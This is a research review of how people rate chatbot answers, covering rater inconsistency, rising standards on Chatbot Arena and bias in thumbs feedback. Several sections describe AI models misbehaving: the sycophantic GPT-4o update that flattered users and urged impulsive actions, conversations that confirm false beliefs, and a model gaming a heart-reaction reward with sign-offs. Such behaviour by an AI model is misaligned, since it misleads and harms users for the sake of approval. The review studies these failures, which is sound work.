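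All 44 cases were already inconsistent before they were sorted, so the 57% classed as non-attitudes is not a share of all ratings, or even of all repeated ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common each category is in general.

The researchers inferred the raters' thinking mainly from the content, because nobody had asked the raters about it. They classed all 18 cases of generic small talk as non-attitudes, reasoning that a greeting gives people no basis for a stable preference. They classed the reply about Kanye West as a constructed preference because they could imagine the same person seeing it as balanced one day and evasive another.

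None of the four categories covers a shift in the rater's standard. The coding was based on the topic, the quality of the response and the pattern of scores, but not on what the rater had seen just before. Suppose the person who scored the greeting 10 had just read a much livelier one. The score would still be coded as a non-attitude, even though the person was comparing the greeting with something definite. Ghafouri and colleagues list reference-point effects elsewhere as a possible source of artefacts, but this coding could not have detected them.

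### Swapping the answer somebody chose

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when someone changes their answer. Psychologists call the failure to notice "choice blindness." In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces and then secretly handed some of them the wrong photograph. People spotted only 13% of the swaps at the time.

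Wu had 50 crowdworkers compare pairs of chatbot answers, 20 pairs each. Half of the choices were followed by a page that showed one answer alone and asked the worker to explain why it was better. Four times per worker, the page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Workers reported 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 workers reported none.

Some workers may have noticed swaps they didn't report. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the worker wrote that the page showed the wrong answer. In 34.5% of the swaps, workers described the answer they had originally chosen, even though the page showed the other one. Only 21% of explanations clearly drew on the swapped answer, and another 35.5% were too vague to match to either. Language models did most of this sorting, and Wu notes that human checks on a sample would make it more reliable.

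The conditions also made swaps easy to miss. The page hid the other answer, whereas real raters often see both, and the selection rules allowed pairs with very similar wording.

Wu's experiment gives developers a reason to distrust raters' explanations of their choices, because some people will sincerely defend a choice they never made. It doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. Workers made them with both answers in front of them and might have made the same choices the next day. Wu did not repeat the comparisons to check this, and leaves test–retest stability to future work.

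A worker's failure to notice a swap isn't evidence that their reference point moved. The swap changed what workers were told about their choice, but it doesn't show what standard they used to make it. Workers with a fixed standard could miss a swap because they forgot which of two similar answers they picked, and a good memory could help workers catch swaps even if their standard rose every hour. Wu's separate training runs with corrupted labels don't settle this, because they test how wrong labels affect a reward model, not how raters come to give them.

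Wu cites a 2014 experiment that suggests a better test. The experimenters secretly swapped people's choices between faces, and the swaps influenced their later choices. A researcher could look for the same effect with chatbot answers by showing raters the original pair again some time after the swap. Finding it would be good evidence that raters partly construct their preferences.

### Ratings, choices and lists of errors

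Two studies from 2023 had already found that the way researchers ask for a judgment can change it. The disagreement that Bansal and colleagues reported between ratings and side-by-side choices looks less severe on closer inspection, because it mostly involved ties. The two methods gave the same verdict for 40.6% of pairs and opposite winners for only 14.2%. For the other 45%, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern among five people who judged the same 120 pairs. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other chose a winner.

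Ties don't explain everything, because two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same proportions of ties and winners would match about 33% of the time, not far below 40.6%. When both of Bansal and colleagues' methods picked a winner, they picked the same one 66% of the time, close to the 68% in the three-day retest, where the method stayed the same. The comparison is rough because the answers and raters were different, but ordinary inconsistency could explain much of what looks like an effect of the method. Bansal and colleagues also used different raters for each method. Thirteen people gave the ratings, and another thirteen from the same crowdworking site made the choices.

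Bansal and colleagues also had raters score two answers shown together. The resulting order differed from the order based on separate ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons. Both methods used the same seven-point scale, so seeing a second answer may have changed raters' standard, as it would if they used that answer as a reference point. But the researchers did not repeat either method, so we can't tell how much disagreement there would have been if the answers had been shown the same way both times.

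Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, compared two groups who scored the same texts from 1 to 5. One group used whatever criteria they thought important. The other first checked each text for a list of errors, such as false statements and repetition. The second group's overall scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error. But the average score across the four models and the human-written references hardly changed. It was about 3.65 without the list and 3.59 with it.

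In the threshold model's terms, the list seems to have changed what people counted as quality, q, more than how demanding they were, r. A developer who looked only at the average score would have missed this change. But the evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because the same people in the second group both marked the errors and gave the scores. Someone who disliked a text overall might mark more errors and also score it lower, which would raise the correlation even if the list had no influence.

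Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that prolonged stress could shift raters' preferences, but they have not yet tested this hypothesis.

### Telling the explanations apart

Contradictory labels could come from inattention, having no opinion, different readings of a word such as "helpful", or a shifted standard. Three tests together could separate these explanations. The table shows the results we would expect if each explanation were the only one at work, assuming that a shifted standard works by contrast.

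| Explanation | Obviously bad answers | Same answer twice, after the same earlier answers | Same answer after excellent ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Rater misses many | Ratings often differ | No consistent change |
| No opinion | Rater catches them | Ratings often differ | No consistent change |
| Different readings of "helpful" | Rater catches them | Ratings match, but other raters disagree | No consistent change |
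| Moved standard | Rater catches them | Ratings match | Fewer thumbs-up |

Hosking and colleagues tested raters' attention by sometimes showing an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored it below its partner more than 97% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise argue that inattention can't explain all their results, because people who pass attention checks still contradict themselves. But raters who catch a completely irrelevant answer can still skim when both answers are decent.

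Raters can also check their own work. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), they reviewed earlier labels and the explanations for them, which helped the researchers separate mistakes from real differences of opinion. If someone withdraws their own label on a second look, it was probably a mistake. Wu's results suggest it would be safer not to tell raters who gave each label, because some people will defend a label they believe is theirs.

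To identify people with no opinion, researchers could add a "can't judge" button and see whether the contradictions become rarer. Repeated ratings won't reveal that raters interpret a word differently, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, a second rater takes it to mean "emotionally supportive" and a third takes it to mean "actionable". Asking about each quality separately should reduce the raters' disagreement if they only understood the word differently. If they still disagree, they probably want different things.

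The most direct test of whether raters' standards move is to randomly assign them to see either several excellent answers or several poor ones first, and then have everyone rate the same new answers. If raters judge answers by contrast with those they saw earlier, the new answers should get fewer thumbs-up from raters who saw the excellent ones, while side-by-side choices between the new answers should stay much the same. The 2013 experiment on search results did something similar with graded documents, but none of the studies described here has tested thumbs ratings of chatbot answers this way.

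Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing at least 20 other items before repeating one, so that people don't simply remember their first rating. But a rater's standard can shift over those 20 items, which would make it hard to tell whether a changed rating came from that shift or from something else. Showing the same few answers just before each repeat would help, although it wouldn't undo slower changes from weeks of use.

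They also recommend 15 to 20 repeated items per person. Even with 20, someone who would repeat their rating 70% of the time in the long run will often get a measured rate as low as 60% or as high as 80%. That is precise enough to compare large groups of raters, but not to decide whether to exclude one person.

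## Blind votes on unchanged chatbots, 2023 to 2024

People often complain that ChatGPT or another chatbot has got worse. Sometimes they are right, because companies change the model behind a product while keeping its name. But users whose standards had risen would make the same complaint about an unchanged model. To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs many people to judge the same unchanged models over a long period, without knowing which models they are judging. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found such judgments in the public vote log of Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by visitors' votes.

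### Four buttons

A visitor to Arena types any prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the answers, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons because it is hard to get so many different people to score answers by one consistent standard.

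Unlike the first two buttons, which record comparisons, "both are bad" records an absolute judgment. In the threshold model, a voter presses it when even the better answer falls below the acceptance threshold r. LMArena, as the site was later called, describes this as a vote that both responses "aren't up to your standards".

The "both are bad" button differs from a thumbs-down in two ways. Voters can use it only when both answers are poor, so they never mark an answer as bad when it loses to a good one. Chiang and colleagues also offered the "tie" and "both are bad" buttons to people who were unsure, so some voters may press "both are bad" to avoid a difficult choice. A plain tie gives even less information about whether the answers were acceptable. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival platform that replaces the tie with "both good", so voters who choose a draw must also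 say whether the answers are good or bad.

### The same pair, month after month

Chen and colleagues used votes from 1 May 2023, two days after Arena added the "both are bad" button, to 14 August 2024. They kept only votes on pairs of frozen models, which do not change, so any change in their ratings must come from elsewhere. Some were dated versions that companies promise to leave alone, such as gpt-4-0314, and others were models whose developers had published a single fixed set of weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Chen and colleagues excluded names like "gemini-pro", which can point to a new model without notice. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs.

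They then compared each pair only with itself, using the regression

chance of "both are bad" = α_pair + β · months since May 2023.

Each pair has its own baseline α, which accounts for how good its two models are, so the slope β depends only on how verdicts changed while a pair was on the site.

| Change per month, in percentage points | May 2023 to August 2024 | January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
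| Voter says both are bad | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| Voter picks one answer | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Voter says it is a tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share when voters pick one | +0.13 | 0.00 |

The average share of "both are bad" votes was 17.1%, so a rise of 1.71 points a month is large. The rise is also visible without a regression. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024, and overall it went from 15.5% to 23.3%. These pairs included small open models as well as gpt-4-0613 and claude-2.0, two of the strongest models of 2023.

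We can roughly convert this into a thumbs-down rate. If the two answers were always either both bad or both acceptable, the thumbs-down rate would equal the "both are bad" rate and rise by 7.8 points. If the two answers were equally good on average and failed independently, each would have a thumbs-down rate of 39% at first (the square root of 0.155) and 48% later, a rise of about 9 points. Either way, a developer tracking one of these models' approval might well conclude that the model had deteriorated.

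The fifteen-month trend joins many short, overlapping comparisons. Most of the votes (92%) are from 2024, and the typical vote is on a pair that was on the site for only about two months. Among the few pairs that lasted at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

Voters' choices between answers were much steadier. Chen and colleagues identified the stronger model in each pair from its wins and losses against all opponents. In 2024, its share of the votes that picked a winner changed by no more than 1.9 points in either direction, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. In the first months of the study, when there were few votes, the stronger model's share dropped by as much as 9.4 points, and from December 2023 it settled 4 to 6 points below its starting level. The evidence that voters' standards shifted while their rankings stayed stable is therefore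 strong only for 2024.

It is slightly odd that ties didn't decline, because a rising threshold should turn some of them into "both are bad" votes as pairs of equally mediocre answers fall below it. If ties and decisive votes had shrunk in proportion to their numbers, ties would have fallen by about 0.4 points a month. The estimated change of −0.09 points a month is too imprecise to rule that out, so the result is compatible with the threshold model but adds little support for it.

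### Harder prompts, changed servers and a new page

People might have started asking harder questions as they learned what chatbots could do, and the kind of question affects how people vote. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that voters were 37% more likely to call a draw on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while how closely matched the two models were hardly mattered.

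To check whether harder prompts explained the trend, Chen and colleagues used tags that a language model had given every prompt in the log, for features such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. The model applied the same criteria to prompts from both years. Adjusting for these tags, the language of the prompt, and whether it involved code or mathematics reduced the trend from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. Also adjusting for the length of the prompt and the conversation reduced it to 1.57.

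This is only moderately reassuring, because these features together explained just 2% of the variation in votes within pairs. Chen and colleagues calculated that unmeasured features would have to be 36 times as important as the measured ones to account for the whole trend. But they calculated this by assuming that a perfect description of the prompts would explain only 2.6% of the variation. If a perfect description could explain 10%, the unmeasured features would need to be only 2.7 times as important.

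Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model did not win more often in 2024, as it should have if Arena's prompts had become much harder. Strong models tend to beat weak ones more often on hard prompts. When Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge answers to 30 prompts on each of several topics, an earlier version of GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B on 97% of prompts about programming games in Python but on only 53% of requests for film recommendations. This comparison would miss prompts that neither model could handle, though.

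A second possibility is that companies changed how they served a frozen model, such as by giving it new standing instructions or a tighter length limit. Such changes often affect how much a model writes, so Chen and colleagues checked the length of answers from 40 models. Only eight passed a strict stability test. Answers from Llama 3 70B got 5.9% longer each month although its weights never changed, which suggests that its hosting or the prompts changed. But "both are bad" votes also rose in comparisons between the eight stable models.

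The groups of votes differ in both their rise in points and their starting average. Chen and colleagues did not divide the rise by the starting average, but doing so makes the groups look much more alike.

| Votes included | Average share of "both are bad" | Rise per month | Rise as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 17.1% | 1.71 points | 10% |
| Easy English prompts, single question | 14.7% | 1.30 points | 9% |
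| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | 13.0% | 1.41 points | 11% |
| Models with published weights | 23.2% | 2.12 points | 9% |
| Models with stable answer length | 11.9% | 1.16 points | 10% |
| Pairs on the site for at least six months | 12.4% | 1.10 points | 9% |

The threshold model predicts something like this, because the curve σ is steeper near 50%, so the same rise in r adds more points to a rate of 23% than to one of 12%. The smaller rises for easy prompts and stable models are therefore only weak evidence that harder prompts or changed servers caused part of the trend. But any influence that affected all the groups equally would produce the same uniformity, whether or not it came from the voters.

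Arena's programmers also edited the code for the voting page 56 times during the study, and eleven of those edits were major. If a new layout had made people press "both are bad" more often, the share of those votes should have jumped at those dates. At major edits, the share moved by an average of 1.6 points, up or down, the same as on 36 dates without a major edit. The share still rose between edits, but the rate is uncertain. Estimates ranged from 1.03 to 2.61 points a month, depending on whether Chen and colleagues split the data at all 56 edits or only at the major ones.

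On 7 August 2024, a week before the log ends, the share of "both are bad" votes on frozen pairs rose by 8.7 points, for no clear reason. Daily traffic also rose by almost 30%, and a new ChatGPT model arrived. The increase in "both are bad" votes equals about five months of the usual drift but happened in a day or so, far too fast for a gradual change in standards. Leaving out the final week lowers the overall trend to 1.56 points a month.

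### Returning voters and newcomers

Arena's voters changed as well. Early visitors may have been lenient enthusiasts, and later ones may have been harder to impress. If so, the average verdict could become harsher even if no voter's standards changed. To test this, Chen and colleagues followed individual voters using the scrambled codes in the log, which are based on network addresses.

| Comparison | Rise in "both are bad" |
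|---|---|
| Same voter, seen over at least one month | 1.90 points a month |
| Same voter, seen over at least three months | 1.74 points a month |
| Same voter on the same pair, at least one month apart | 2.30 points a month |
| First recorded votes of people who arrived at different times | 1.25 points per month of arrival |

The third comparison is the strictest because it holds the voter and the models constant. It is also the smallest, with 11,642 votes from 1,292 voters, and the margin of error puts the estimate between about 1.0 and 3.6 points. These voters could still have changed what they asked. Adjusting for prompt content barely changed the estimate (2.24 points after adjustment), but this adjustment has the same weakness as the earlier one.

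Newcomers had no recorded history on Arena that could have raised their standards, yet their first votes on a given pair were 11.6 points more likely to be "both are bad" in August 2024 than in May 2023. People seem to have arrived with higher expectations, perhaps from using ChatGPT or other assistants elsewhere. The comparison can't rule out that the 2024 newcomers were simply more critical people.

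People with more practice on the site also tended to judge more harshly. Within the same calendar month, those who had already cast at least ten votes were 2.56 percentage points more likely to say that both answers were bad. Frequent ChatGPT users in the survey of 450 crowdworkers showed the opposite pattern, but they knew which chatbot they were rating.

Network addresses identify voters imperfectly. People in an office can share one address, and one person may have different addresses at home, at work and on a phone. Some apparent changes within a voter may therefore be changes in who was using the connection, and some apparent newcomers may have been regulars. These errors make the two results harder to separate, although there would have to be many of them for either result to come entirely from the other.

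### One strong model or months of progress

Arena draws the models for each vote, so chance largely determines whether a voter's previous pair included a strong one. Researchers can therefore test for short-run contrast. If voters judged each pair against the last, as speed daters did with successive partners, they should be more likely to choose "both are bad" right after a pair that included a strong model.

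Chen and colleagues found no such effect. They measured model strength on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point gap means ten-to-one odds in favor of the stronger side. For each 100 Elo points by which the better model in the previous vote was stronger, the chance of a "both are bad" verdict fell by 0.11 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. When they compared each voter only with themselves, it fell by 0.25 percentage points, so verdicts were, if anything, slightly milder.

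A model's rating is only a rough guide to the answer the voter saw, because strong models sometimes answer poorly. The voter's previous recorded vote may also have been days earlier. Both problems would hide some of the contrast effect, but they wouldn't turn a large effect into a slightly negative one.

Chen and colleagues use adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in full in 1964, to explain a standard that rises over months but is unaffected by the last answer. According to Helson, people judge things against an adaptation level, a kind of running average of what they have experienced. If a user has seen answers with an average quality of 5, an answer of quality 6 seems good. One brilliant answer hardly changes an average built up over hundreds, but a year of better chatbots might raise it to 7, and the answer of quality 6 would then seem poor.

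They also cite range–frequency theory, which Allen Parducci proposed in 1965. It takes into account the whole spread of what someone has seen. The judgment J of an item is

J = w · R + (1 − w) · F,

where R is the item's position between the worst and best items the person has seen, F is the share of items that rank below it, and w is the weight on the first part. Suppose the worst answer a user has seen scores 0 and the best scores 10, so an answer of quality 6 has R = 0.6. If seven out of ten earlier answers were worse, F is 0.7, and with w at one half, J is 0.65. If only three out of ten were worse, J falls to 0.45. A user who accepts anything above 0.5 would now reject the answer, although the best and worst answers are the same as before.

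The two theories' predictions can differ. A few extraordinary answers would raise the top of the range and lower R for everything else, but would barely change the average. We can't tell from Arena's votes which theory is right, because nobody recorded what the voters had seen elsewhere. Most of what they had seen must have come from outside Arena, since the log has fewer than four votes per voter on average.

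The models did improve steadily. A model picked at random from the August 2024 votes would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet across all models, "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last. Chen and colleagues compare this to a treadmill, with people's standards rising as fast as the models improve. The comparison is slightly too simple, because the share had been as low as 13.8% in between, and the last figure covers only two weeks, one of them after the unexplained jump.

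Because models improved at an almost constant rate, anything else that grew steadily over the same months would fit the votes equally well. For example, advertising may have raised people's expectations, or people may have started to rely on chatbots for more serious work.

### Re-anchoring with frozen models

If everyone's standards rise together, developers can measure the rise on some models and subtract it from the ratings of others. Chen and colleagues tried this on eighteen frozen models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. Seventeen showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, and the average rise was 1.40 points a month. Someone who monitored each model separately would have concluded that almost all were getting worse.

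For each model, the researchers used the frozen pairs that did not include it to estimate how much the share of "both are bad" votes changed in each calendar month. They then subtracted those changes from the model's own share. For example, if a model's share rose from 12% to 20% while the share for other pairs rose by 7 points, the adjusted share would rise from 12% to 13%. With this correction, the average trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

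The correction doesn't depend on why the votes changed. If all models had faced harder prompts, their votes would have drifted together and the subtraction would have worked just as well, so its success isn't evidence that the voters' standards caused the drift. The correction also removes any real change in what people need from a chatbot, which is why Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both the raw and the adjusted figures. For a stricter anchor, they suggest showing people the same saved prompts and answers at intervals, since a frozen model still receives new prompts every day.

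LMArena (2025) uses a frozen model for a different purpose. Its scores are only relative, so it fixes Mixtral 8x7B's at 1114 whenever it calculates its rankings, which gives the other models' scores a constant reference point. The fixed score doesn't measure whether people still find Mixtral's answers acceptable.

The drift can also affect comparative rankings. Tang and colleagues describe how Arena has treated a draw as one win and one loss for each model, which pulls their ratings together. Suppose voters pick a winner 64% of the time and choose the stronger model in two-thirds of those cases. Counting every other vote as half a win, the stronger model scores 61%, a lead of about 75 Elo points. If "both are bad" votes then increase until only 50% of votes pick a winner, its score falls to 58% and its lead to about 58 points, even though voters who pick a winner still choose it two-thirds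 of the time. The order of the models stays the same, and when Chen and colleagues left all ties out of the ratings, the results barely changed. But a developer who used the size of the gap would do better to keep "both are bad" votes separate, and to take the same care with thumbs labels from different years.

### A higher bar or a closer look

Voters could have become harder to please without raising their thresholds. They may have learned to spot invented facts and faulty code, which would make the same answer seem worse. In the threshold model, this would lower q and leave r unchanged. Chen and colleagues use "pickier" for both this change and a raised threshold, and "both are bad" votes can't distinguish the two any better than thumbs can.

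The distinction matters for training because voters who notice more mistakes give better feedback, whereas higher standards only change the scale. Some indirect evidence suggests that closer scrutiny was not the main cause. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students check the facts in 160 Arena comparisons, and the students favoured GPT-4 Turbo over two weaker models more often than ordinary voters did. Against Llama 2 13B, GPT-4 Turbo won 81% of the time with Arena's voters and 87% to 89% with the two student raters. If the public had started checking as carefully, the stronger model's share should have gone up in 2024. But those pairs were unusually lopsided, and closer scrutiny of two flawed answers might only reveal more flaws in both.

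Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy testing new models. These people probably follow AI progress more closely than casual users do, so their standards may have risen faster. Voting was optional, so a change in who voted could also contribute to the trend.

Chen and colleagues' study appeared only in November 2026 and seems to have drawn no published reply. Its log ends in August 2024, when the best chatbots were far weaker than today's, and raters' standards may have risen faster or slower since. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) lists two releases of votes that include the text of the answers, one with 106,134 votes from June to August 2024 and a later one with 135,634 from April to July 2025. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) pools these releases and keeps "both are bad" as a separate outcome, but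 for a different purpose.

Extending the trend into 2025 would be difficult. Most of the 53 models in the later release are new, so there may be few unchanged pairs to compare with 2024. LMArena also introduced a new voting page in May 2025 and reported a substantial increase in hard prompts and coding. On the new page, people can continue the conversation after a vote, and the next two models receive the earlier answers as context, so even a frozen model no longer starts with the same context. Researchers could run a better test by showing new voters saved text answers from 2024 beside the original prompts and checking whether more people now reject both.

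## Thumbs data from deployed chatbots

People visit Chatbot Arena to judge models. People who press a thumbs button in ChatGPT or Claude usually came to get something done, know which product they are using, and see one answer at a time. Developers train on these clicks but publish little about them, mostly totals and averages. None of the published analyses set out to test whether users' standards shift.

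### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please users at the expense of good judgment. This included flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

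On 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and reported no training run that left out only the thumbs signal, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks.

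Before the release, OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users. Such tests compare thumbs, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, and this one suggested that people liked the new version. But counting thumbs-up can't show whether a model has learned to get them by being agreeable. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and none of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' positive response and decided to release the update, a decision it later called wrong.

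The episode is good evidence that thumbs can favour agreeable answers, but not that raters' standards moved. OpenAI did not test whether reference points played a part, and people's enjoyment of agreement could explain the result by raising an agreeable answer's perceived quality q without changing the acceptance threshold r. Flattery may also lose its appeal once people expect it, in which case a short trial would overstate how much they like it. Daily approval rates for people who kept the new version could have shown this, but OpenAI's account doesn't include any.

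### A year of Claude ratings

Anthropic has published more detailed figures in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 563,612 conversations that Claude users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. The sample included about 42,857 conversations from each full month, and users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of the total. The last column of the table below converts some of the monthly thumbs-up rates into the gap between quality and threshold in the threshold model.

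| Month | Thumbs-up | Implied q − r |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 75.7% | 1.14 |
| December 2024 | 72.8% | 0.98 |
| March 2025 | 80.8% | 1.44 |
| July 2025 | 83.7% | 1.64 |
| September 2025 | 81.2% | 1.46 |
| October 2025 | 83.7% | 1.64 |

With samples this large, chance would rarely move a month's rate by more than about 0.4 points, so approval among people who clicked really did rise. Between the two Octobers, the gap between answer quality and users' standards grew by about 0.5. That could mean Claude's answers improved by 0.5 while users' standards stayed the same, or that the answers improved by 2 and standards rose by 1.5.

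Arena's voters became harsher about frozen models in 2023 and 2024, which is compatible with Claude's rising approval because Anthropic kept releasing new models. But approval didn't simply track those releases. It barely moved when Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out in May 2025, going from 81.7% in April to 81.5% in May and 82.3% in June. The largest gains came between December and March. Anthropic's monthly figures also combine all models, so they can't show whether approval of any single version fell as users got used to it.

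The mix of requests also changed, as software development's share of the rated conversations shrank and topics such as mental health and relationships grew. If coding answers get a thumbs-up 70% of the time and all other answers 85%, a drop in coding from 40% to 20% of ratings raises the average from 79% to 82% with no change in quality or standards. ChatGPT's ratings could shift in the same way. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* says that "Asking", or requests for information and advice, is a growing and highly rated category. According to a passage from the underlying research quoted by National Review, the higher ratings come from both direct user feedback and an automatic classifier.

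Sharma and colleagues mainly studied what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has it if it could lead someone to believe false things, adopt value judgments that aren't their own, or act against their own values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that the neighbours are spying on them, or write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged. A language model graded each conversation for this potential. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds of harm and consistently across topics.

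Ratings differed when there were signs that the harm had already happened. Approval was still above average when users had come to hold a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. It was well below average when users had acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own, and these users often expressed regret. When someone rates a response can therefore matter even if their standard never changes, because a person who rates a draft message before sending it can't yet regret having sent it.

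A reward model trained on clicks like these might favour disempowering answers, but Anthropic's main training signal seems to do so less. Sharma and colleagues took 360 invented prompts that invited harmful validation or advice, sampled 32 answers to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. The share of disempowering answers among those picked changed little when the model had more answers to choose from. The reward model therefore lacked the strong preference for these answers that one would expect from raw thumbs data, but it didn't reliably discourage them either.

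Sharma and colleagues warn that people who click are self-selected and may respond mainly to notably good or bad answers. They advise against comparing the absolute rates with those in general Claude traffic, but still consider the trends informative. They accept that the kind of person who clicks may have changed, which could make the trends misleading too.

### Who presses the button

Very few answers get a rating. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied a coding assistant that Google's developers use. Over nine weeks, 372 developers exchanged about 36,000 messages with it and rated about 200 of them (0.6%), in 2% of their conversations. Nam and colleagues think developers have too little reason to interrupt their work to give a rating. The 0.6% rate is still several times the rate of heart reactions at Meta.

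A low response rate does no harm if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to click. Suppose instead that dissatisfied users are k times as likely to click as satisfied ones. Selection then divides the odds of a thumbs-up by k, and among people who click,

P(thumbs-up) = σ(q − r − ln k).

Selection therefore has exactly the same effect as a higher threshold. If dissatisfied users are twice as likely to click than satisfied users, the effect is the same as raising every rater's threshold by ln 2, or 0.69. The table shows how many users would be satisfied if 80% of clicks were thumbs-up, roughly the figure for Claude.

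| Dissatisfied users click | Share of all users satisfied |
|---|---|
| Half as readily as satisfied users | 67% |
| Equally readily | 80% |
| Twice as readily | 89% |
| Four times as readily | 94% |

A change in k can also look like a change in standards. If 89% of users are satisfied and k rises from 2 to 3, approval among those who click falls from 80% to 73%, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Moving the thumbs-down button to a more convenient place might be enough to raise k.

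It isn't clear whether k is usually above or below 1. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) assume in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that dissatisfied users click more. They cite their own earlier filing, which describes a product where 34% of feedback was positive but true quality was 83%. In the simple model above, dissatisfied users would have to click more than nine times as readily as satisfied users to produce that gap. Thumbs-up outnumber thumbs-down by four to one in Claude's data, but this doesn't show that satisfied users click more readily, since most answers may be good.

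If dissatisfied users do click more, loss aversion could be the cause. But a dissatisfied user may also hope that a complaint will get the fault fixed, while a satisfied one already has what they wanted and can leave. A company could estimate k by asking a random sample of users to rate the answer they just received, but this would not identify its cause.

Han and colleagues report retention figures for new users of Meta's assistant that could lead readers to the same mistake. A thumbs-up ratio 10 points higher on a person's first day went with 5% higher odds of being active in the second week, and a thumbs-down ratio 10 points higher went with 7% lower odds. The thumbs-down relationship is about 1.5 times as strong on a log scale, which resembles loss aversion, but hearts had a stronger relationship than either, at 8%. These are correlations, and people who press thumbs-down on their first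 day may have come with requests that the assistant couldn't handle.

### Complaints written in the chat

To compare written feedback with thumbs ratings, Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the sentiment of each message a developer sent after an answer. About 7% of all messages were negative and 1% positive. Together, these written reactions were some 13 times as common as thumbs clicks. When two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, the model's labels matched theirs 75% of the time. Only 32 answers had both a thumbs rating and a clearly positive or negative written reaction. The two tended to agree, but there were too few cases to tell how closely.

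Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in about 110 conversations from public logs and found a similar imbalance. Negative feedback was frequent, especially later in a conversation, and praise was rare. WildChat, one source of the logs, gave people free access to a chatbot in return for sharing their conversations. In the labelled WildChat conversations, 30 of 34 second user messages contained feedback, as did 85 of 86 from the fifth onwards.

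Much of this negativity comes from how Liu and colleagues defined negative feedback, which included rephrased requests and requests for more detail. Under that definition, asking for labels on a chart's y-axis counts as negative, though the user could still give the chart a thumbs-up. Nam and colleagues also suggest that the imbalance arises because users often have to say what is wrong to get a better answer, but don't need to reply when the answer is right.

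The same reason could explain why complaints come late. Satisfied people stop, so longer conversations contain a larger share of people who still don't have what they need. At Google, conversations with negative sentiment averaged about 10 messages, compared with 6 for positive and 4 for neutral ones. The rise in complaints is not good evidence that users become stricter as a conversation goes on unless we can follow the same people and account for those who left.

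### Is user feedback too noisy to use?

Some feedback rewards the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues found that people sometimes praised a chatbot for complying with a harmful request. *WildReward* (2026), which builds a reward model from about 186,000 pieces of written feedback, notes that users often react badly when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request. Correcting for this improved the reward model's scores on safety tests. Han and colleagues had the same problem with hearts. Filtering the data helped only marginally, so they relied on a separate safety reward. Hearts also tended to come at the end of a conversation, and a model trained too hard to earn them started adding "Bye! Sending Love!" to its answers.

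Liu and colleagues also tested whether written feedback improves a model. They first trained two small models towards answers that had drawn praise and away from those that had drawn complaints, ignoring the rest of the feedback's content. One model improved, though sometimes only slightly. The other hardly changed on a benchmark of short questions and got worse on a harder benchmark.

They then had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, either from scratch or after reading the complaint, and trained the small models on the rewrites. The results were again mixed. One model trained on WildChat data scored 6.86 on the short questions when the rewrites used the complaints and 6.38 when they didn't. On the harder benchmark, it scored 23.4 with the complaints and 28.0 without them.

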